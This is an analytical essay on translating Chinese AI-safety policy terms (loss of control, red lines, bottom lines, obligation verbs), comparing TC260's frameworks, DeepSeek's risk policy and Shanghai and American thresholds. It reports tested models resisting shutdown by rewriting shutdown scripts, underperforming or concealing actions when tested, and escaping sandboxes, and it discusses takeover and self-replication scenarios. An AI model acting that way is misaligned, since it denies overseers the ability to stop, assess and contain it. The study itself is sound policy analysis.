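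Sometimes the controller is the operator. Framework 3.0 describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, and concludes that such behaviour challenges AI's *caozuo kekongxing* (操作可控性, "operational controllability") and the ability to interrupt it. Zhang uses "controllability" in a similar engineering sense when he lists it with robustness and explainability as qualities that current machine learning lacks. He also thinks that intelligence and control conflict, because a machine needs some freedom to become more intelligent.

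In other texts the controller is the state. The slogan *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", calls for technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. Sheehan read the older phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" similarly, as a demand for sovereign control. *Zizhu* also means "autonomous" and describes AI systems that act without instructions, so readers could mistake the word-for-word translation "autonomous and controllable" for a description of an AI agent.

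The controller can also be humanity. Xi Jinping said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 contain the same demand. This wording does not specify which humans should be in charge. Sheehan and Singer write that the party fears AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". A Chinese official who calls for human control of AI can therefore also mean party control, while an American company that uses the phrase probably means control by its own staff.

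"Controllable" often describes something other than the AI system. Framework 3.0 recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under supervision, and describes them as *fengxian kekong* (风险可控), meaning that the risks stay manageable. It also calls for a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" sandbox in a section heading. Framework 2.0 says that safety guardrails, the filters around a model, ensure the "controllability" of generated content. Counting uses of "controllable" would therefore mix shutdown switches with content filters and sandboxes.

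The phrase *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), "break away from human control", is more precise. It specifies that humans had the control, and its subject is the AI system. Translators do not always distinguish it from *shikong*, since both can be translated as "loss of control".

### Three versions of the Governance Framework

TC260 has used all of these terms in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which has had an official English text since the first version. The table gives the main phrases, with the English for version 2.0 taken from Tsinghua CISS's quotations of the framework.

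| Version | Chinese | English | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | 未来脱离控制的风险 | "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" | AI that seeks power |
| 2.0 (2025) | "自我意识"觉醒、脱离人类控制 | "Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control" | AI that seeks power |
| 2.0 | 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons | Misuse by terrorists |
| 2.0 | 失控风险 | "uncontrolled risks" | Threats to human survival |
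| 3.0 (2026) | 可信应用、防范失控 | "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" | A governing principle |

The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) uses "loss of control" for a malfunction. The phrase appears alongside "performance degradation" and "interruption" in an entry on AI in finance, energy, traffic and medicine, which lists improper use and outside attacks as the causes. A separate entry, under ethical risks, covers the scenario an American reader would expect, in which an AI system acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. The heading of that entry uses the word "uncontrollable", so a search of the English text for "loss of control" finds the entry on malfunctions but misses this one. None of the four principles in version 1.0 deals with keeping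 AI under control.

The Straits Times and China Daily (2025) both report that the principle *kexin yingyong, fangfan shikong* (可信应用、防范失控) entered the framework in version 2.0, in September 2025, so it predates version 3.0. The 2.0 text called for strict prevention of *shikong* risks that threaten "the survival and development of humanity", which is the framework's clearest statement that *shikong* can mean a danger to the whole species. It also called for technology to develop in a safe, reliable and controllable way and for AI to stay under human control.

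The English of that sentence is poor. *Shikong fengxian* (失控风险) here means the risk that AI goes out of control, but "uncontrolled risks" are dangers of any kind that nobody has contained. A reader of only the English could mistake the passage for a general promise to manage risks well.

TC260 also rewrote the scenario in which AI seeks power. In version 2.0, a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence comes before the AI system acquires resources and copies itself. The English ending also changed, from "attempting to seize control from humans" to "competing with humanity for control". This probably reflects a new translation rather than a softer policy, because Reuters had translated the ending of the 2024 scenario as "competing with humans for control".

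Chinese AI researchers sometimes use words like "self-awareness" loosely, though the term can make the same passage sound like science fiction. logogram notes that the 2021 paper co-written by Gao Wen, on AI that surpasses human thinking, links "consciousness" to AI that evades human control. In English-language research, the nearest terms would be "situational awareness" (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and "scheming" (the hidden pursuit of its own goals). If TC260's drafters meant something similar, their scenario is closer to current American concerns than it looks.

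Weapons risks are harder to compare. Version 1.0 warned that AI could help people without expertise design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and called this "misuse of dual-use items and technologies". Version 2.0 describes much the same danger as *shikong*. Here the term refers to losing control of the knowledge, as extremists obtain it and existing control systems fail. An American framework would put this under chemical and biological risks, as DeepSeek does. Sheehan and Singer also discuss it separately from loss of human control over advanced AI.

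Version 2.0 does not always keep the two apart. One measure has the English heading "Fostering consensus on collaborative response to loss-of-control AI risks", but it opens with controls on who may use AI in nuclear, biological and chemical settings. A request that developers regularly test whether their models could go out of control comes only at the end. Other measures fit loss of human control much better. Sheehan and Singer mention "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and a rule that humans keep the final decision at critical stages.

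Commentators on version 2.0 stressed the extreme scenarios. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy, and gave AI-designed weapons and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour as examples. An interpretation on the regulator's website referred to "AI breaking loose". Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the focus on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily, but listed national security and social stability alongside the survival of humanity. These comments suggest that *shikong* covers more than technical faults, but the commentators do not agree on its meaning, and their articles are not part of the framework.

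In version 3.0 TC260 kept the principle's title but replaced most of the text below it. The first risk is now *zhinengti xingwei shikong* (智能体行为失控), agents whose behaviour goes out of control. The reference to human survival has moved to another principle, and the line about safe, reliable and controllable technology is gone. Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response replace them. The principle also calls for preventing abuse and malicious use, so misuse by people now comes under a heading about loss of control. It still requires that AI always remain under human control.

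The move from future superintelligence to present-day agents makes the term more practical, but the framework describes some of the most relevant behaviour without using *shikong*. An entry called *xingwei pianli yuqi* (行为偏离预期), "behaviour departs from expectations", covers models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box beside it describes reported cases:

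- Models changed or disabled a shutdown script so that they could carry on with a task.
- Models noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done.
- Models broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

English-speaking researchers would treat all three as warning signs of loss of control. TC260 lists them as inherent flaws of models, alongside invented facts and weak safety training. The chapter's introduction lists *tuoli renlei kongzhi* separately, among AI's wider effects on society. A reader who searches version 3.0 only for *shikong* will find the passage about a broken warehouse robot but miss the one about a model that refuses to shut down.

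### DeepSeek's fourth category

每日经济新闻 lists four risk areas in DeepSeek's policy summary. The last is the word *shikong* on its own, which makes the summary a good test of translation.

| Source | Wording | What it adds or drops |
|---|---|---|
| 每日经济新闻 | 失控 | The bare category |
| Liu, in Chinese for Yicai | Humans may lose the ability to reliably steer a model, modify it or shut it down | Adds who loses control, and of what |
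| Yicai Global | "loss of control" | Drops Liu's explanation |
| TechNode | "loss of control" | No explanation |
| ChinaTechNews | "loss of control, including autonomous self-replication and self-improvement" | Adds two behaviours, but not who loses control |

"Loss of control" is a sound translation of the heading, but the English reports omit the explanation that lets readers compare it with other policies. Yicai Global's article leaves out the sentence about steering, modifying and shutting down a model, even though it carries the byline of Liu Xiaojie, who wrote the Chinese article.

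Replication and self-improvement, the two behaviours in ChinaTechNews' version, differ somewhat from the risk Liu describes. A model could copy itself to another computer and still obey an order to stop, or refuse to stop without making any copies. The two descriptions are compatible if the behaviours are ways humans might lose control, but the English sentence reads as if they were the loss of control itself.

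In September 2026, Reuters described the government's frameworks as preparation for "AI escaping human control". That wording suits the passages with *tuoli renlei kongzhi*. Applied to DeepSeek's category, "escaping" would add the suggestion that the model acts to get away. In Liu's explanation, people could lose the ability to modify a model for any reason, including their own mistakes.

Liu's explanation also closely matches the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Like DeepSeek, the code uses the term "systemic risks", and it lists them under the same four headings, except that it adds radiological and nuclear risks to the chemical and biological ones. DeepSeek may well have taken its categories from the code. If so, *shikong* is a translation of the English phrase, and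 the code's definition would be a better guide to this category than the word's other uses in Chinese.

The Chinese report also uses *bu kekong* (不可控), "uncontrollable", to describe what happens after a developer releases a model's weights. DeepSeek then has less control over how other people use the model, and its server-side filters are not included in the download. The model may be working exactly as its new user wishes. Using "loss of control" for both meanings would confuse misuse of open weights with a model that nobody can shut down.

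A recent evaluation by Concordia AI shows what the category might cover. According to ChinaTechNews, it found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's guardrails, and 12 per cent with them. This is the same kind of behaviour as in TC260's box, and it fits Liu's explanation well. It is evidence that a model may resist shutdown in a test, which falls far short of humans being unable to stop it.

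### When two documents mean the same thing

English definitions differ as well. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the concern in Google DeepMind's framework as a misaligned model that might interfere with its operators' ability to direct, modify or shut it down. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) shortens this to models that may "resist human shutdown or control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more strictly, as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

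| Document | Who loses control | Of what | How far it must go |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's summary, as Liu explains it | Humans | A model | They cannot reliably steer, modify or shut it down |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The operators | A misaligned model | The model interferes with their control |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Everyone | One or more AI systems | No clear way to regain control |
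| Framework 2.0, on self-awareness | Humanity | AI after a leap in intelligence | It competes with humanity for control |
| Framework 2.0, on weapons | Existing control systems | Weapons knowledge | Extremists can use it |

DeepSeek and Google DeepMind describe largely the same risk. Both refer to people losing the ability to direct, change and stop a model, and neither requires the loss to be permanent. Google's wording is narrower because it covers only cases where the model itself obstructs people. If engineers could not shut down a model because of a fault in their own software, the incident would fit Liu's wording but not Google's.

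The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control overlaps with DeepSeek's and Google's only in severe cases. Suppose a model disables its shutdown script and an engineer stops it ten minutes later by cutting the power. DeepSeek and Google could reasonably count this as a failure of control, but the international report's definition would exclude it because the engineer regained control. Framework 2.0's self-awareness scenario is closer to the international report's definition, although it assumes a particular path to loss of control. The weapons entry matches none of the others and belongs with the American sections on chemical and biological misuse.

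Researchers have tried to develop more precise English terms for these differences. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a report that reviewed definitions from AI, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity and proposed three grades: "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats assessing loss-of-control risk separately from assessing system safety. Either distinction would help with Chinese texts, where *shikong* can refer to a robot that stops working or to the end of human control over AI.

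Two documents cover the same risk only if they match on who loses control, what they lose control of, whether the loss can be temporary, and how misuse is treated. If a Chinese document uses "shikong" without defining it, its tests or safeguards may indicate the meaning. A shutdown test suggests loss of human control, while a limit on access to weapons data suggests the spread of that data. Emergency stops are weaker evidence because factories also install them for ordinary malfunctions.

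Even documents with matching definitions may measure the risk differently. Liu reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model's ability to deceive people from its inclination to do so, and also considers what resources the model can use and where it runs. Yicai Global also left this out. A company that tested only whether its model could evade shutdown would learn little about how often the model would try.

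## Red lines, bottom lines and risk thresholds

*Hongxian* (红线), "red line", is a limit that nobody may cross. *Dixian* (底线), literally "bottom line", is a minimum that someone must maintain. Both words are common in Chinese policy on subjects unrelated to AI.

A stock phrase in farm policy is *shouzhu 18 yi mu gengdi hongxian* (守住18亿亩耕地红线), "hold the red line of 1.8 billion *mu* of farmland" (about 120 million hectares). *以底线思维化解风险*, a commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, uses *dixian* in the phrase *shouzhu dixian, fangfan xitongxing fengxian* (守住底线，防范系统性风险), "hold the bottom line and prevent systemic risks". Both phrases use the verb *shouzhu*, "hold", and the farmland red line is itself a minimum, so the terms differ more in emphasis than in logic, with *hongxian* drawing attention to the violation and *dixian* to what must be preserved.

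A red line can also be a warning to someone else. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) analysed the "four red lines" that China set out for the United States in late 2024, the most important being Taiwan. CFR thought Beijing probably knew that Washington would not respect them, and wanted grounds to blame Washington for what followed. Calling something a red line therefore doesn't show that the speaker can enforce it, or even expects others to respect it.

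### Why "bottom line" misleads

In English, the bottom line is the last line of a company's accounts and, by extension, the final result or main point. Negotiators also use it for the least they will accept, which is close to the Chinese meaning, but few readers will think of that sense in a policy text. China Daily, paraphrasing Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, reported that TC260's framework aims to "guard the bottom line of national security, social stability" and humanity's long-term survival. An English reader could take this to mean that security is the framework's main concern. Wang meant that security, stability and survival must not fall below a minimum. Taipei Times (2025) put quotation marks around "bottom line" when it reported Xi Jinping's call to prevent systemic threats, which signals that the phrase is unusual but does not explain it.

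*Dixian siwei* (底线思维), "bottom-line thinking", means working out how badly things could go and preparing for that. It has little to do with results. The Huanqiu commentary explains it with a 2020 remark by Xi that officials should estimate difficulties more fully and think about risks more deeply. They must also establish where the bottom line is before they can hold it.

Translators either keep the phrase "bottom-line thinking" or explain it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, kept it in *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, its translation of the official summary of a 2019 speech at a training session for officials. South China Morning Post's *Beijing tells cadres to prepare for the worst*, which covered the same session, explained the term as being prepared for the "worst-case situation".

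Translating *dixian siwei* as "worst-case" thinking is more useful to most readers, but it causes a problem when a speaker also mentions *jixian siwei* (极限思维), literally "limit thinking". The Week's *Xi Jinping tells national security team to prepare for 'worst-case scenario'* quotes Xi as calling for "bottom-line thinking and worst-case scenario thinking", where the second phrase translates *jixian siwei*. Meng, in *The Value and Significance of Bottom-Line Thinking*, describes this as a related concept, the habit of thinking a major issue through to its most extreme circumstances. A translator who has already used "worst-case" for *dixian siwei* needs another phrase for *jixian siwei* to avoid repetition.

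Weng (翁, 2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, applies bottom-line thinking to AI in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. Weng uses a "Chernobyl accident" in AI as the example of what policy must avoid, and proposes rules on safety thresholds, worst cases and redundancy. Other proposals cover transparency and harms passed on to later generations, such as energy use. Since thresholds are only one of many tools in this scheme, an official who calls for bottom-line thinking on AI is not necessarily calling for a threshold.

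### Three things a red line can limit

In writing on AI, a "red line" can mean a behaviour a system must not show, a way people must not use it, or a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

The *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) defines red lines as "behaviors that AI systems must not exhibit". The best-known list of this kind is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Scientists from China and the West agreed on it at the second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024. According to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024), those present included Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

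Under the statement, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The list also covers serious cyberattacks and deceiving the system's designers. Several of these limits apply to what a system is *able* to do, even if it never does it, which makes them similar to the capability thresholds in company frameworks. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists also presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

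IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says that developers must demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing.

How much the language of such a statement matters is clearest from the group's first one, of October 2023, which called for red lines without listing any. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from a research centre at Berkeley, prints it in English and Chinese. The two versions differ in three places:

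- The English speaks of red lines that, "if crossed", mandate termination. The Chinese specifies that an AI system does the crossing.
- In English, developers "should" show that their systems will not cross the lines. The Chinese has *bixu* (必须), "must".
- The English asks them to show this "to regulators' satisfaction". In the Chinese they do so to obtain the regulators' approval (*pizhun*, 批准).

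Someone reading only the Chinese text could reasonably conclude that the scientists wanted a licensing system, though the English supports that reading less strongly. Both versions distinguish red lines from capability thresholds (*nengli yuzhi*, 能力阈值). Models above the threshold must be registered, and systems that cross a red line must be shut down.

A ban on a use, by contrast, applies however weak the model is. The EU's AI Act, for example, forbids social scoring, and an organisation could break that rule with very simple software. Developers of open models can forbid uses in a licence, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that such restrictions do not reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified copy.

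*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) uses "red line" to mean a threshold at which the risk is too high for a developer to continue scaling or deploying a system. The developer must then pause and work out how to make the system safe. Under the rubric, a company could also set separate red lines for open-sourcing a model. DeepSeek's policy summary, which governs such releases, includes a "risk red line".

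Agreeing on a danger and setting a measurable threshold for it are separate tasks. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door sessions on both. Participants first worked toward a shared understanding of unacceptable risks, then discussed diplomatic routes to "measurable and enforceable red line thresholds".

### Red and yellow lines in the Shanghai framework

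The framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI adds a yellow line (*huangxian*, 黄线) as a warning before the red line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already proposed both lines, and presented the yellow line as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need stricter safety procedures.

Version 1.0 of the framework followed in July 2025. Shanghai AI Lab published test results at the same time in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which defines the lines in two ways. In the abstract, red lines are "intolerable thresholds", meaning points on a scale, and yellow lines are "early warning indicators". In the introduction, red lines are "unacceptable outcomes", meaning events in the world, and yellow lines are "concrete threat scenarios" that could contribute to those outcomes.

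The biological red line is defined as an outcome, without a number. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes it as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs it with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions on biology and laboratory work, but a score on these is only evidence of how close a model may be to the outcome.

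The laboratory interprets a model's score by considering together where people deploy the model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which abilities make the harm possible. It then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a companion document for open-weight models (Tse and colleagues) that changes what each zone requires.

| Zone | Models in general, 2025 report | Open-weight models, 2026 companion |
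|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release of the weights |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged or restricted release |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both | Suspension of release |

The framework reached version 2.0 in July 2026. Tse and colleagues describe its red lines as unacceptable outcomes and its yellow lines as early-warning indicators that warrant stronger measures. They list red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. They also call the document "Framework 2.0", which is easy to confuse with TC260's Framework 2.0 of 2025.

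The companion sets the lines lower for open-weight models than for closed models with the same abilities, because a download does not include the developer's filters and anyone can pass on a copy without safeguards. Tse and colleagues also consider society's resilience. For example, a model might be acceptable only where DNA suppliers screen their orders. Developers are to weigh these factors together rather than test each one separately.

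In the 2025 tests, none of the 18 models crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. These results are too old to describe current models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February 2026, and Concordia AI reported in an August headline that "multiple models cross key threshold" on its own risk monitor. It is unclear from the headline whether this threshold is a yellow line, a red line or neither.

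The version numbers can also be misleading. AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, has listed "F1.5" as current, but F1.5 is the February test report, not a revision of the framework's rules.

### How the lines compare with American thresholds

A capability threshold in an American framework usually describes something a model can do and the safeguards that ability requires, so the yellow line is its nearest counterpart. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. "Critical" capability is closer to a red line, because OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

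Matching thresholds by wording gives a different answer from matching them by consequence. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers a model that could help novices create known biological threats, which is very similar to the Shanghai red line on lowering barriers to harmful agents. But OpenAI responds by adding safeguards, while the Shanghai response is to suspend.

OpenAI describes an ability while the Shanghai framework describes an outcome, so the gap is smaller than it looks. A dangerous model with effective safeguards might never produce the outcome, and could stay in the yellow zone. Safeguards are a much weaker defence for open weights, so the difference between the two approaches matters most for the kind of release that Chinese developers favour.

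The lines and thresholds also fail to match in other ways:

- Most American frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The Shanghai framework has a red line for large-scale manipulation, which Google DeepMind's framework also covers but many others do not.
- Unlike an American company's thresholds, the Shanghai framework and its companion are recommendations to developers in general, so Z.ai's part in writing the companion does not by itself commit the company to suspend anything.
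- The EU's code of practice asks for "clear and measurable thresholds", the yardstick in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a table that covers both American and Chinese developers. An outcome such as "lowering barriers" is understandable, but a developer still has to decide how to measure it.

American frameworks also define thresholds differently from one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that company frameworks differ in their risk tiers and in how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. Some provide for deleting a model's weights, while others only provide for pausing development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that xAI and Magic, unlike most companies, rely heavily on benchmark scores. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* notes that the frameworks often leave their reasons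 for choosing a threshold implicit. How closely a Chinese red line matches an American threshold can therefore vary widely between companies.

### Two sentences, four translations

A sentence in the 2023 IDAIS statement shows the problem with *hongxian*: 一旦某个人工智能系统超越此红线，该系统及其所有的副本须被立即关闭. The verb *chaoyue* (超越) can mean "cross" or "exceed". For *dixian*, Weng describes a standard of prevention that aims at *AI fengxian dixian fangkong yu changtai kekong* (AI 风险底线防控与常态可控), roughly "bottom-line prevention and control of AI risks, and controllability in the normal state". Each passage has two defensible English translations, and its entry in a comparison table would depend on which one was used.

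| Term | English version | Table entry | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hongxian* | "Once an AI system crosses this red line, it and all its copies must be shut down immediately." | Forbidden behaviour | The system does something forbidden | Shutdown |
| *hongxian* | "Once an AI system exceeds this limit, it and all its copies must be shut down immediately." | Risk threshold | A measurement passes a set level | Shutdown |
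| *dixian* | "to hold AI risks to a minimum standard of safety and keep AI controllable in normal conditions" | Minimum standard | Safety falls below the standard | None given |
| *dixian* | "to guard against the worst AI risks and keep AI controllable in normal conditions" | Worst-case planning | None given | None given |

In a table with a column headed "Has risk thresholds?", the second and third versions would probably be marked "yes" and the other two "no".

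The first version of the IDAIS sentence is better, because the context largely settles its meaning. The statement uses a separate word for a capability threshold, and its next lines require developers to prove that their systems *will not* cross the red lines, which is a prediction about behaviour.

Context helps less with Weng. The contrast with "normal" conditions favours the worst-case reading, and Weng's proposals under the same heading include worst cases. But they also include safety thresholds, so Weng could instead mean a minimum standard.

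Reading further in the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 report makes the meaning of "red line" less clear, because the abstract supports "threshold" and the introduction supports "outcome". A speaker's usage elsewhere doesn't settle the meaning either. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Brian Tse of Concordia AI described red lines as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community", but the companion he co-wrote two years later used the term for outcomes.

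Context is also the first thing lost when someone reduces a document to a headline or a table cell. A table with separate columns for who or what the line limits, what triggers it and what must follow would preserve most of the important context. Where the Chinese text gives no trigger or response, as with Weng's bottom line, the corresponding cell should stay empty, with the original term, *dixian*, beside it.

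## Words that say how binding a rule is

The verb used with a red line partly determines how firmly the line binds a developer. Chinese rules use a few words to express obligation, and several of them have both a strong and a weak English translation.

| Chinese | Usual English | Force in a formal text |
|---|---|---|
| *bixu* (必须), *xu* (须) | must | Duty |
| *yingdang* (应当), *ying* (应) | shall, should, must | Duty |
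| *bude* (不得) | shall not, must not, may not | Prohibition |
| *keyi* (可以), *ke* (可) | may, can | Permission |
| *yuanze shang* (原则上) | in principle, as a rule | General rule, usually with exceptions |

### Why *yingdang* becomes both "shall" and "should"

In a Chinese law, *yingdang* creates a duty, although in conversation it usually gives advice, as in "you should see a doctor". The Legislative Affairs Commission of the National People's Congress Standing Committee, which works on the text of national laws, issued drafting rules in 2009. Under those rules, *yingdang* and *bixu* do not differ in substance, and drafters normally use *yingdang* for duties. Official English versions of Chinese laws therefore tend to translate *yingdang* as "shall". If a law uses both words, its drafters probably did not intend the *bixu* clauses to be more binding than the *yingdang* clauses.

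Translators use "should" for *yingdang* partly because that is the word's everyday meaning. Some also avoid "shall", which many English drafters have given up. American federal plain-language guidance, for example, tells officials to write "must" for a duty. "Must" would keep the force of *yingdang*, which "should" weakens from a duty to advice.

Technical standards use these words more strictly. GB/T 1.1-2020, the Chinese standard on how to write standards, assigns *ying* to requirements, *yi* (宜) to recommendations and *ke* to permissions. These match "shall", "should" and "may" in the drafting rules of ISO, the international standards body. If a translator of the generative AI standard wrote "should" for *ying*, an English reader couldn't tell its requirements from its recommendations.

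A strong verb does not give a document legal force. The generative AI standard is voluntary, so *ying* there marks what a company must do to conform. A company that uses *bixu* in its own policy is still free to change that policy.

### Prohibitions, permissions and exceptions

*Bude* is a plain prohibition. "Must not" translates it clearly, but "may not" is ambiguous. "The release may not proceed" can mean that the release is forbidden or that it might not happen. *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears* (Faisal, 2026) uses "may" for a possibility in its headline and "may not" for a prohibition in the article.

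*Ke* and *keyi* give permission. A company that *ke* suspend a release may do so but does not have to. Company policies also use *jiang* (将) and *hui* (会), both usually translated as "will", to announce what the company intends to do. Many Chinese clauses have no such word. For example, a clause may simply state the size of a committee, and the translator has to decide whether the English needs "must".

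*Yuanze shang* usually signals that a rule has exceptions. If a university announces that staff *yuanze shang* may not travel abroad during term, staff would understand that this is the normal rule and that someone can approve exceptions, even if the notice doesn't list them. The literal translation, "in principle", can suggest in English that a rule exists only in theory, or that the details are still open, as when two sides "agree in principle". "As a rule" or "normally" is often closer.

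### What DeepSeek's policy summary contains

DeepSeek's document of 3 December 2026 is a useful test because several news outlets reported the same rule in different words. Its full title is *DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要*, "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary". Guancha, a Shanghai news site, described the first three of its four risk areas on 4 December, and the newspaper Beijing News gave the most detailed account of the fourth:

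- Cyberattacks: a model's ability to carry out attacks on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks: whether a model makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, release or spread such weapons.
- Harmful manipulation: persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying decision-makers whose choices have major effects.
- Loss of control of a model: the examples include self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, and seeking power.

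In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The answers can differ between its two release channels, which are the online service, offered through its website and its API (the interface that lets other companies' software use the model), and the release of open weights. ChinaTechNews reports that each channel needs its own approval, so a model cleared for the website does not automatically qualify for download. Before DeepSeek releases any model as open weights, it tests the model without the filters that protect its online service.

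DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models available only through controlled interfaces.

| Tier | Position in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the leading controlled models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters and committee approval |
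| L3 | Level with or above the leading controlled models | Red-line analysis that finds an internally recorded safety margin, and committee approval |

Each risk area has its own comparison, and a model's overall ranking does not count. A model with average general ability could therefore be L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for every other area.

The tier boundaries also move as other companies release models. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a set of cyber tests and the best controlled model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model falls into L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, although it is as dangerous as before. DeepSeek could reasonably reply that withholding its model would now achieve less, since attackers can download a stronger one.

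The red-line analysis, which draws on the Shanghai framework, uses five types of red line across the four areas, according to Guancha. DeepSeek also estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Cheng lists five things it records: severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, how much risk the model adds, and how much risk accumulates.

Small qualifiers make some of these promises much weaker than others. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with *every* general-purpose model, but a technical report only "where appropriate" (*zai shidang qingxing xia*, 在适当情形下). For an L2 model, it must *complete* the tests without filters, but only *consider* (*kaolü*, 考虑) releasing the model in stages. It could consider a staged release, decide against it and publish all the weights at once without breaking the rule.

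The ethics committee that oversees the policy has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Guancha reports that the committee reviews major changes to the policy and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. Both Liu and Beijing News use *xu*, "must", for approval of weights in L2 and above. ChinaTechNews says the staff who evaluate models have to be independent of those who manage releases. However, the committee's members from the product team help decide whether to release the product.

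### The original and the English version

On the evening of 3 December the technology site IT Home located the document in the "transparency centre" (*touming du zhongxin*, 透明度中心) of DeepSeek's website. Cheng printed the PDF's address, and TechNode linked to the same file. The next day Guancha reported that DeepSeek had removed the document from the site, and published screenshots of the page before and after. Guancha's account relied on copies that social media users had saved. A later ChinaTechNews article does not mention the removal.

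There is no sign of an official English version. One would not be surprising, since DeepSeek has issued English versions of other documents, including its explanation of how it trains its models. But TechNode, which writes for English readers, linked to the same file that Cheng had given Chinese readers. Faisal quotes several of DeepSeek's sentences in English without naming a translator, but the quotes may come from a news agency's translation, so they don't establish that DeepSeek wrote them in English.

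The Chinese reports do not put the L3 rule in quotation marks either, so the best guide to DeepSeek's wording is where they agree. Cheng, Guancha and the news portal ifeng all use the construction *chufei … fouze bude* (除非……否则不得), "unless …, may not", followed by the same phrase for releasing open weights. All three also describe the safety margin (*anquan yudu*, 安全裕度) as internally recorded. Reporters paraphrasing independently would be unlikely to agree so closely, so these words are probably DeepSeek's own.

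The rule is roughly that DeepSeek may not release the weights unless the red-line analysis concludes that an internally recorded safety margin remains between the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) and the red line.

### How the accounts of the L3 rule differ

The table compares each account with this reconstruction. The last column gives the most likely origin of the difference.

| Account | Form of the rule | The margin | Origin of the difference |
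|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng | Unless …, may not | Internally recorded | None |
| ifeng, article | Unless …, may not | Internally recorded | None of substance |
| ifeng, page summary | "In principle" may not, unless … | Internally recorded | Chinese paraphrase |
| Guancha | Unless …, may not | Internally recorded and "sufficient" | Probably Chinese paraphrase |
| Liu | Only if … can | A "sufficient" buffer, with an internal record | Chinese paraphrase |
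| Yicai Global | May, only after … | "Sufficient", with "traceable internal written records" | Chinese paraphrase, with additions in English |
| TechNode | Cannot, without … | "Documented evidence" of a "sufficient" margin | English paraphrase |
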